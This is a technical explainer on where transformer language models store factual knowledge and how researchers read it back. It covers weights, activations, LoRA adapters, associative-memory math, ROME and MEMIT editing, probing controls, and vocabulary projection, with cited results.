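# Reading stored content from transformer weights and activations

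## Where a transformer keeps information and three ways to read it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training on a large body of text sets its parameters, which number from about a hundred million in small models of 2019 to many billions now. Facts such as Paris being the capital of France are stored somewhere in these parameters, but no table inside the model lists them. Reading stored content means recovering it as words. Researchers do this by inspecting the parameters without running the model, by translating the intermediate vectors the model computes on some input, or by letting the model write text as usual.

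### One prompt, from embedding to answer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first splits it into tokens, the words or fragments of a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 items for GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this research rests). An embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary item, and the vector for each token starts that token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

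$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention part of the layer and $m$ the output of its feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix. The head multiplies the current token's vector by the query matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors of that token and the earlier ones by the key matrix to get keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the results into proportions that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The value and output matrices determine what information moves. The head multiplies each source token's vector by both, scales the result by that token's proportion, and adds it to the current token's stream. In the example,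 a head can carry "France" from the fourth token to the fifth, "is", where the model makes its prediction.

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) describes its two matrices as a memory, with keys in the first and values in the second. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key, passes the match scores through a nonlinear function, and adds up the values weighted by the results. Attention also has keys and values, but the model computes them from each input, whereas the feed-forward ones are parameters. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a key that matches "Michael" together with "Jordan" and a value that adds "plays basketball" to the stream.

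After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary item, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed 225 prompts like this one (15 phrasings for each of 15 countries) through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered from 0. They applied the unembedding matrix to the last token's stream after every layer, as if each layer were the final one. On average, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. One head in layer 9 carried much of the information about the country to the last token. Its value and output matrices also turned the bare embedding of a country into names of capitals without a prompt,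 so part of the fact is stored in attention parameters. The feed-forward part of layer 10 then added a vector that moved the stream away from the country and towards the capital. Decoding this vector alone showed neither name, because it was nearly perpendicular to both. Its effect appeared only after the layer had added it to the stream.

Researchers still disagree about which parameters store most of these facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) placed them in the network's middle feed-forward layers, with attention copying the result to the last token. Geva and colleagues' results for GPT-2 were more mixed. When they cancelled the early feed-forward layers, the share of subject-related words in the subject's decoded vector fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention. But attention was mainly responsible for extracting the attribute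 that the prompt asked for, and in 30% of the cases where it did so (39% in the larger GPT-J), at least one head stored the pairing of subject and attribute in its own parameters.

Where facts are stored also varies with the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the feed-forward account for GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models. The Qwen result depends somewhat on the test. It appeared when the researchers corrupted the input and restored the early attention layers' clean activations, and when they set those layers' outputs to zero, but swapping corrupted activations into the layers barely changed the outcome. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also favours feed-forward storage, with attention supplying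 information to the feed-forward layers, while *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, still lists both locations as hypotheses. Reading only the feed-forward matrices will therefore probably miss some stored content.

### Parameters, memory states and activations

Parameters are the most permanent of a transformer's stores, since they are the same for every input once training ends. Activations, which include the residual stream and the attention pattern, exist only for a particular run. Memory states fall between the two, because the model writes them during a run and uses them later in the same run. The most common is the key-value cache, which saves the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step of generating text. Some architectures instead use fast weights, a small matrix that they update as they process the input.

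Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, assigns information from training to the weights and information from the input to the activations, but concedes that this oversimplifies a little. With the France prompt, for example, the residual stream contains "Paris" by layer 10, although the word was nowhere in the input. The parameters supplied it in response to the word "France". Beckmann compares content in the weights to a standing belief, and content in the activations to a belief that is active at the moment. An activation can therefore reveal content from the parameters, but only content that the current input has called up.

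The phrase "attention weights" has two meanings. *Attention Satisfies* (2023), like many papers, uses it for the attention pattern, the proportions that a head computes on a given input. Others use it for the query, key, value and output matrices, which are parameters. A pattern can show that "is" draws heavily on "France" in one run, but it holds no fact about France, while the matrices may well hold one. The terms "attention pattern" and "attention parameters" distinguish the two.

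### What each route needs

Inspecting weights means doing arithmetic on the parameters without running the model. Dar and colleagues, for instance, multiply a head's value and output matrices, then multiply the product by the embedding matrix on both sides. The result is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item, and a high number in row "France" and column "Paris" suggests that the head maps "France" to "Paris". This is an approximation because, in a real run, earlier layers have already altered the vectors the head receives.

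To decode activations, a researcher runs the model on an input, takes out a vector and translates it. A fixed readout translates the vector with matrices the model already has, as Lv and colleagues did with the unembedding matrix. A trained decoder instead uses a separate map or model, fitted on vectors with known content.

Generation requires no access to the model's weights or activations. It needs only a cue, such as a question or the opening of a passage, that does not contain the answer. *Mostly Reading* (2026) examines whether small add-ons to a model hold the documents used to train them. It rewrites each test question as a sentence with a blank and leaves the document out of the prompt, because the model could otherwise get the answer by reading the document.

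| Route | Access to the model | What else it needs | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting weights | Parameters | Usually the base model, for comparison; for a trained weight reader, many sets of weights with known content | Nothing in the model under study |
| Decoding activations | Parameters and internal vectors | Inputs that call up the content; for a trained decoder, labelled examples | The model, up to the chosen layer |
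| Generating text | Outputs only | A cue without the answer in it | The whole model, once for each token |

### Weight updates and LoRA adapters

The parameters of a trained model mix everything it learned, and nobody has a complete list of what that was. A weight update is the difference between a model's weights after and before some further training, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. It is easier to study because the subtraction removes whatever the two versions share.

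Most experiments use updates in the form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. The adapted model computes with $W + BA$. For a square matrix of width 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. Many pairs of thin matrices give the same product, because $(BM)(M^{-1}A)$ equals $BA$ for any invertible $M$, so two adapter files can contain different numbers and do exactly the same thing. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts what an adapter does from its weights alone, and has to account for these equivalent pairs before it can compare adapters.

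Adapters are small enough to produce by the thousand, but they are useful mainly because the experimenter chooses what to write into them. *LoRAcles* trained adapters on small sets of documents, then trained a language model to take the adapters' weights as input and answer questions about the documents, so each answer can be checked against a text. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) also relies on synthetic updates with labels.

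"Known content" can still mean either text that a model was trained to reproduce or text that only shaped its training data. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover skill documents, which are short instructions for a class of tasks, from adapters. They distinguish recitation adapters, trained to print the document, from behavioural adapters, trained only on answers that the document had shaped. They treat results on recitation adapters as an upper bound. Behavioural adapters are more common in practice, and reading them requires inferring the instructions from a change in behaviour. Success on adapters also doesn't guarantee success on a whole pretrained model, which has no convenient earlier version to subtract.

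### Present, decodable, used, stated

Reports of recovered content often conflate four claims: that the content is present in the weights or activations, that some decoder can recover it, that the model uses it, and that the model will state it.

Presence is the weakest of these and the hardest to rule out, because a decoder may fail even when the information is there. Decodability is therefore always relative to a particular method. Swadha and colleagues trained a map from adapter weights to text that recovered about one bit of a 1,000-token document. A different method, which ran adapters of the same type inside their base model, recovered thousands of bits.

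A probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal vectors, can recover information that the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three internal units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output copies only the second unit. A probe would recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, although changing that unit would not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that real probes can mislead in other ways. A probe for parts of speech may have learned to track word frequency, and a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

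Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the decodable information and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Probing and intervention can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects, and found last-layer vectors from which a probe could read the count but which no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing certain vectors flipped the answer although probes recovered little from them. Interventions can also mislead. If a model keeps two copies of some information and the probe finds the one the model does not use, editing that copy changes nothing. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) shows how this leads to the false conclusion that the model does not use the information.

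Content that a model has retrieved may still fail to appear in its text. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of the correct capital in favour of common words, and that without examples in the prompt the model tends to continue with something safe like "not". Blocking this suppression raised the correct capital's average probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) reports a related gap in a system that converts a document directly into an adapter. A probe detected answer words in the converter's internal vectors even when the adapted model answered wrongly, though those words may never have reached the adapter.

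### Why a correct readout needs a swapped input

Suppose a decoder receives a vector from the France prompt and prints "Paris". If the decoder is a language model, its own knowledge of capitals and the wording of the request may be enough for a good guess. A swapped-input control tests for this by keeping the request the same, replacing the vector or weights with those of another item, and scoring the output against the original answer. If the score stays about the same, the answer did not depend on the vector or weights.

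Two results from Swadha and colleagues show why this check matters. They scored each recovered document by the share of the original's key instructions it contained. One method compressed the adapter's weights into a learned prompt for a writer model and scored 22.7%. Another used the weights to look up keywords and similar instruction lines and scored 22.3%. With another skill's adapter as input, the lookup method fell to 1.6%, while the learned-prompt method stayed at 22.5%. The learned-prompt method's writer also received the keywords and instruction lines from the lookup, and its nearly unchanged score shows that it didn't use the learned prompt. The writer that ran the adapter scored 43.7% with the right adapter and 1.3% with a wrong one.

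The drop can overstate how much the right input helps. The model card of *LoRAcle*, a weight reader for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports the reader's prediction loss (lower is better) on 181 adapters not seen in training. The loss was 1.80 with the adapter's own weights, 2.68 with another adapter's and 2.49 with random noise. Wrong weights did more harm than noise because the reader based its predictions on what they encoded. Part of the gap between right and wrong weights therefore reflects how much the wrong weights mislead the reader, so noise or no input is a fairer baseline.

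Badger trained decoders to reconstruct a 512-token input from a transformer's final vector. They recovered 5.01% of the tokens from a trained transformer and 4.67% from an untrained one, so the 5.01% is weak evidence that the vector stores the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use a simpler representation as the baseline, such as the identity of the word, and measure only what the full representation adds to it.

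A reader that passes the swap test can still get facts wrong. The *LoRAcle* card warns that the reader reliably recovers an adapter's subject area and tone but sometimes attaches a correct event to the wrong name.

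## How content is written into a weight matrix and what it takes to read it back

The standard model of how one weight matrix can store many facts is the linear associative memory, which dates from work by Teuvo Kohonen and by J. A. Anderson in 1972. Each item in it is a pair of vectors: a stored key $k_i$, which serves as an address, and a stored value $v_i$, which the memory should return for that key. Multiplying the value by the transposed key gives a matrix, the outer product of the two, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all $N$ items:

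$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

To look up item $j$, one multiplies $W$ by $k_j$. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, split the result into a signal and a noise term:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^{\top} k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^{\top} k_j)$$

If the keys have length 1, the first term is $v_j$. The second term is interference, the sum of all the other values, each multiplied by the overlap (dot product) between its key and the key presented. Perpendicular keys cause no interference, but a $d$-dimensional space can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular keys.

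Training produces sums of much the same kind. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) derived the training gradient for a single matrix between fixed input and output embeddings. Each training step adds the outer product of an output embedding and an input embedding for every possible pair of tokens, weighted by the error in the model's predicted probability for that pair. The trained matrix is a weighted sum of these outer products plus what remains of its random starting values. The weights are uneven. Earlier work reviewed in *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) found that token frequency and similarity between embeddings both affect how much the items interfere.

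### Two items in a two-by-two matrix

Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. The two outer products add up to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Presenting $k_1$ returns $(1, 0.6)$, which is $v_1$ plus 0.6 times $v_2$. Presenting $k_2$ returns $(0.6, 1)$.

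Someone who has $W$ but not the keys might try a singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into perpendicular input and output directions and ranks them by strength. The output directions of this $W$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with strength 1.26, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with strength 0.63. The first is an equal mixture of the two stored values and the second is their difference, so neither is a stored value. The input directions, $(2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt{5}$, aren't the keys either, because SVD always returns perpendicular directions and these keys aren't perpendicular.

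The input $(1, -0.75)$ returns $v_1$ exactly, because the second row gives $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Finding this input requires both keys, because it must be perpendicular to $k_2$ and have a dot product of 1 with $k_1$. Without the keys, knowing that some input returns $(1, 0)$ doesn't show that $(1, 0)$ was stored, because $W$ is invertible and so every vector in the plane is the output for some input. For example, $(1, 0.5)$ returns $(1, 1)$, which was never stored. $W$ alone determines the output for any input, and its rank gives a minimum for the number of stored items, but it doesn't determine which items were stored.

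A better writing rule improves lookups with the right key, but a reader without the keys still finds the same mixtures as before. Kohonen's least-squares rule, which *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) later used to edit image generators, minimises the total error over all pairs. For the two items here, it gives a matrix with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, which returns $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$ without interference. The matrix's output singular vectors are still $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, though the second is now the stronger.

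### Many lists of items for one matrix

Put the values in the columns of a matrix $V$ and the keys in the columns of $K$, so that $W = VK^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $G$ of matching size,

$$(VG)(KG^{-\top})^{\top} = V\,G\,G^{-1}K^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The columns of $VG$ are a new set of values and those of $KG^{-\top}$ are a new set of keys, and together they produce the same $W$. In the example, setting $G = W$ gives the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the values $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. With these keys and values, the memory has no interference, and $(1, 0.6)$ is an intact stored value rather than a corrupted one. No calculation on $W$ can show which of the two sets of keys and values is the original.

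Attention parameters have the same freedom. The score between an earlier token $x_i$ and the current token $x$ is $x_i^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q\, x$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$ leaves every score unchanged because $M$ cancels. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer choices of $M$. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. LoRA factors can be changed in the same way, so a single column of $B$ or row of $A$ has no fixed meaning.

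In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by treating the query-key product as one matrix and the merged value and output parameters as one vector. They prove that, for a single head with a numerical output, anyone who can submit arbitrary input vectors and see the exact outputs can recover both products with about $d^2$ queries. With several heads, different parameters can give identical outputs on every input, so no number of queries can tell them apart. For example, when two heads have the same attention pattern, the output depends only on the sum of their value-output products, so content can move from one head to the other without changing the output.

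Feed-forward layers are partly exempt, because the nonlinear function between their two matrices acts on each neuron separately, so a general $G$ would change the output. Each neuron's key and value are therefore well defined, apart from order and scale. But a neuron's key-value pair need not be a fact, since, as Beckmann notes, models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons. He also points out that the same multiplication can be understood as detecting patterns in the input, so the arithmetic doesn't determine whether a matrix works as a memory.

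### How many items fit

Two random unit vectors in a space with a large number of dimensions $d$ are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each additional item therefore adds interference with a squared length of about $1/d$. These contributions point in unrelated directions, so for $N$ items their squared lengths add up to roughly $N/d$, compared with 1 for the signal. Zhong and colleagues derive the same ratio for keys and values with random Gaussian entries. If the memory counts as full when the interference is as strong as the signal, it holds about $d$ items. It holds far fewer when the keys are related. For example, if the other keys all overlap with the presented one by 0.6, three unrelated values are enough to make the interference as strong as the signal.

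However, a language model usually needs only to score the right word above the others, not to recover the exact vector. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a $d \times d$ matrix can store enough to do this for nearly $d^2$ items. They assume that the input and output embeddings are fixed random unit vectors, that no two inputs share an answer, and that the reader has the input's embedding and picks the highest-scoring word from the full list of output embeddings. Under these conditions, the plain sum of outer products gives the right answer for all $N$ inputs with high probability, as long as $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$.

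The proof considers the gap between the correct answer's score and a rival's, which has mean 1 and variance about $2/d + 2N/d^2$. The interference vector may be long, but its direction is roughly random, and only the small part that lies along the two candidates' embeddings affects the gap. When $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the interference has about ten times the squared length of the signal, but the gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.15, so a rival almost never outscores the correct answer. Without a list of candidates, someone who retrieved this vector would see mostly noise.

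The assumption that every input has its own answer is strong, since thousands of people, for example, were born in London. An item that shares the rival's answer adds about $1/d$ to the variance instead of $2/d^2$, and capacity can fall back to about $d$. Capacity is also $d$ when the embeddings are perpendicular, which rules out superposition, the storage of more items than there are dimensions.

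For a matrix of rank $m$, the theorem gives a capacity of nearly $md$ items instead of $d^2$, which is the figure that applies to low-rank updates such as LoRA adapters. A feed-forward memory with $m$ neurons can also store nearly $md$ items. Nichani and colleagues trained both full linear memories and feed-forward ones, and found that capacity grew as the theory predicts when they counted a set of items as stored at 99% accuracy.

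They then gave a one-layer transformer a synthetic task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, in which the model must find the subject and relation among filler tokens and supply the answer. The model can answer every question if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters number about $SR$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the attention part is large enough to filter out the filler tokens and that no two relations share answers. In their experiments, more attention parameters compensated for fewer feed-forward parameters. Two models can therefore store the same facts in different places, which may partly explain why studies of pretrained models disagree about where facts are stored.

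Capacity describes what a matrix can hold after training. During training, a simplified version of the same model with many more subjects than relations went through a stage where it had learned the relations but not yet the subjects. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France gives the capital of a random country. A correct readout of its weights would show an association between "capital" and a list of capitals, and a careless reader could mistake any of them for a stored fact about France.

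### Writing one fact and writing thousands

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested the linear account by using it to write. Its method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of a middle feed-forward layer as the memory. The key is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output there. This differs from the view in which each neuron is a separate memory item. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces $W$ with

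$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key for "Space Needle" and $v_*$ the value that leads to "Paris". The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of those keys, so the researchers estimated $C$ from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the write away from directions that other keys use heavily, much as $(1, -0.75)$ avoided $k_2$ in the small example.

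The researchers made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, inserting one false statement at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. On questions about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Each edit works in only one direction, so a statement that begins with Seattle and ends with its landmark needs a separate edit. The linear account is therefore accurate enough to use for editing, but training may not store facts in the same form, since a layer can accept an edit without having held the original fact.

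A ROME edit is easy to isolate when the weights from before and after the edit are available. The difference $\hat{W} - W$ is a single outer product, in which every column is a multiple of $\Lambda$ and every row a multiple of $C^{-1}k_*$. SVD therefore finds one output direction and one input direction, and the matrix $G$ is a single number, so only the scale and sign are undetermined. Multiplying the input direction by $C$ gives the direction of $k_*$, and multiplying that by $\hat{W}$ gives the direction of $v_*$. Methods that infer an edit from changed weights can use this structure.

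MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts thousands of facts in a single pass, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes. It looks for the weights that best fit the old and the new pairs together, a problem that *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves in closed form. With the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and the new values in those of $V_1$, and with equal weight on old and new pairs, the update is

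$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Each fact still contributes one outer product, but the inverse at the end depends on all the new keys, so each contribution changes with the rest of the batch. The singular vectors of $\Delta$ are mixtures, for the same reason as in the two-item example, and $G$ is again fully free. Once there are more facts than dimensions, linear algebra alone cannot separate them, even with a complete list of keys.

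MEMIT also distributes each fact over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that each layer takes an equal share of the remaining gap between the current hidden state and the target. Editing one layer shifts the activations in all later ones, so the method recomputes the keys after every layer, and the same fact ends up in several matrices under different keys. The changes made by ordinary training are probably even harder to separate, because training alters all the layers over many steps and leaves no record of which keys it used.

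### Keys come from earlier layers

Most of the keys so far have been vectors that somebody could write down. In a transformer, the keys are activations that earlier layers compute, and a file of weights doesn't list them. ROME gets $k_*$ by running the model with each of 50 short random passages in front of the subject's name and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. To get $v_*$, it searches for a vector that makes the later layers predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output, while changing their predictions for "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

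Reading content back from a weight matrix also depends on the other layers. Suppose an analyst has isolated a clean input direction from a weight change. The analyst can identify the name it stands for by running candidate names through the earlier layers and finding which one produces the closest activation, but only if the candidates include the right name. Turning an output direction into a word requires the later layers or a decoder that replaces them. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix skips those layers, but this sometimes fails, as it did for the layer 10 vector in GPT-2 small.

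The two directions also contain different parts of the fact. *SUIT* (2025) describes such editing methods as encoding the entity in the key, and the relation and attribute in the value. A perfect translation of the value could therefore give "located in Paris" without identifying what is located there. This may be one reason LoRAcle sometimes gets names wrong.

Memory states raise the same problem. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, writes its input into a running sum of outer products, so recovering text from that sum again requires the keys. Standard attention stores keys and values separately in the key-value cache and compares queries with keys through an exponential function, which suppresses weak matches. Zhong and colleagues estimate that, with this function, accurate retrieval needs a key dimension that grows only with $(\log N)^2$, while linear attention needs one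 that grows with $N$.

### How far trained models depart from the linear account

Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear memory's response to a sum of two embeddings is always the sum of its responses to each. So it can't store a fact that is true only of a combination, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan". A feed-forward layer can, because its first matrix and nonlinear function can produce a key specific to the pair. The linear account therefore describes the second matrix much better than it describes the whole layer.

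A more basic problem for the account is that embeddings may not be arbitrary addresses. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise the links of a large graph in which many long paths branch out from one central node. The training data included complete paths to only some of the end points, yet the models produced complete paths to the others. This should be extremely hard to learn with a lookup memory, which would have to chain many separate lookups. They propose that the models had arranged the nodes' embeddings to reflect the layout of the graph, so that the dot product of two embeddings indicates how close the nodes are, even if they never appeared together in training. In such a memory, a high score between two items is weak evidence that the training data linked them. The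 results so far come from symbolic tasks like this one, not from natural language.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related form of storage, using invented facts that assigned random attributes to 4,096 subjects under up to 16 relations. A one-layer model with trainable embeddings memorised all the facts with 128 dimensions, whereas a model with frozen random embeddings needed 512 for 16 relations. In the trainable version, each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a linear map for each relation recovered the attribute almost perfectly. With frozen embeddings, the same test recovered attributes only at chance.

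They then froze the trained network, drew a new set of random facts, and replaced only the subject embeddings with ones that encoded the new facts. The frozen feed-forward layer still answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, because it had learned to select the attribute that a relation specifies, whatever the facts were. Inspecting this layer's matrices would have revealed no facts about subjects, since those were stored in the embeddings.

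When Ravfogel and colleagues gave such a model too few dimensions, between 78% and 84% of its errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% by chance. Such an answer is stored content, but the resulting statement is false.

The evidence for pretrained models is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to predict the output embedding of an attribute from the vector at the subject's last token. They tested three of the five on a human-curated set of facts that the models knew. The probes' top choice was correct in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The signal was clearly weaker in the input embeddings than in later layers, and strongest about three quarters of the way through the network. So in these models, much of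 the structure appears only after many layers have contributed to the vector, and a probe on the vector cannot show which of their matrices supplied the fact. These results are also correlational, since Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the selection mechanism by intervention only in their small models.

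## Reading trained matrices and weight changes without running the model

Retrieving an item from a matrix of outer products requires its key, and a weights file doesn't list the keys. It does contain the embedding matrix, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. An analyst can try these vectors in place of the missing keys, and can turn a matrix's outputs into words by comparing them with the same vectors. This technique is called vocabulary projection. Mor Geva's group first applied it to the value vectors of feed-forward layers, and Elhage and colleagues applied it to small attention-only models with one or two layers. Dar and colleagues then extended it to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a full transformer.

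### Projecting parameters into the vocabulary

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, and let $E$ be the matrix with these embeddings as its columns. For a feed-forward neuron with key $k$ and value $v$, the projections are

$$E^{\top}k \quad\text{and}\quad E^{\top}v$$

Each neuron has two lists of scores, with one score per token in each. The highest-scoring tokens in the first list are those that best match the neuron's key, and the highest-scoring tokens in the second are those the neuron makes more likely when it is active. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 345 million parameters, the top entries in both lists for neuron 400 of layer 21 are almost entirely months and their abbreviations.

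Attention matrices act on pairs of tokens, so their projections are tables:

$$S_{ab} = e_a^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q\, e_b \qquad\qquad T_{ab} = e_b^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_a$$

The query-key entry $S_{ab}$ estimates how strongly token $b$ attends to an earlier token $a$. The value-output entry $T_{ab}$ estimates how much attending to $a$ raises the score of $b$. Both formulas use the product of two matrices, which avoids the ambiguity of the separate factors. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, of which Dar and colleagues read only the 50 largest.

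The query-key table for head 5 of layer 22 pairs names with parts of names, such as "Jones" with "ovich" and "Rogers" with "opoulos". The value-output table for head 13 of layer 19 pairs first letters with the last tokens of words, such as "R" with "senal" (arsenal), "G" with "vernment" and "N" with "farious". This head apparently helps spell words that the tokeniser has split.

None of these is a fact about the world. The closest are from heads that specialise in geography. Head 6 of layer 16 pairs "India" with "Mumbai" and with "Modi", and "Pakistan" with "India". These associations are sensible, but the table doesn't show whether the second word names a country's city, leader or neighbour. In a real run, the rest of the prompt and the other layers would have to supply that.

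The formula for keys involves an approximation. A neuron responds to the dot product of its key with the incoming vector $h$, and an exact translation into vocabulary terms would be

$$h^{\top}k = (h^{\top}E)(E'k)$$

where $E'$ is a right inverse of $E$, meaning that $EE'$ is the identity matrix. Dar and colleagues replace $E'$ with $E^{\top}$ because a person can read only the top of each list. They took random vectors, kept the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and measured how well the shortened lists reproduced the original dot products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the standard inverse 0.10. With much longer lists the order reversed, so the transpose is a choice for human readers and not the more accurate translation.

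### How far to trust the word lists

In one test of the projection, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and compared the top 100 words in the projection of each hidden state with the top words of the parameter vectors most active in producing it. The overlap was greater than for randomly drawn hidden states. In another test, a neuron's key and value shared more top words than a randomly matched key and value did. These results connect the word lists to the model's computation, but the first required running the model.

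Two other tests compared models. In the first, the researchers projected the parameters of pairs of BERT models trained from different random starting values, and matched layers by the similarity of their projections. Each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, but without the projection the matches looked random. In the second, they used the vocabulary to translate hidden states from GPT-2 medium into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained to classify film reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 attempts and did no better than guessing (50%) in the rest, so a common vocabulary evidently captures only part of what the two models represent.

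The printed examples also give too favourable an impression. Dar and colleagues chose the attention heads by hand from the model's 384. They drew the neurons at random, but only from the roughly 5% whose key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 words. Even among the chosen heads, some query-key lists contain apparently unrelated pairs, such as "psychiat" with "Mechdragon". Nobody compared the high-scoring pairs with a list of facts that the model can state, so there is no error rate for facts.

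Some failures follow from the method itself. A value vector in the last layer goes almost directly to the unembedding matrix, so its scores approximate its effect. Many later layers may each respond to a value vector from an early layer, and the projection leaves out those responses. Keys respond to a layer's input, which in the first layer is embeddings with only position information added, but in later layers is vectors that earlier layers have rewritten. Early value vectors and late keys should therefore be the hardest to read. Some early neurons are still readable, though. For example, the lists for one neuron in GPT-2 medium's first layer are full of words about television.

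Dar and colleagues also leave out the bias terms and the normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before each part of a layer. They argue that normalisation affects only a vector's length, but GPT-2's normalisation also multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, which can change the vector's direction. Parameters gave readable lists without normalisation, though the researchers did apply it to hidden states. They also assume that a single matrix turns the last vector into scores. BERT has a nonlinear network at that point, and the theory doesn't explain why matching its layers still worked.

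Researchers can train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a transformer in which most connections are absent and found that 12 to 31% of its weights each had a single short description of what they were used for. That is a high share for individual weights, but it applies to a model designed to have readable weights.

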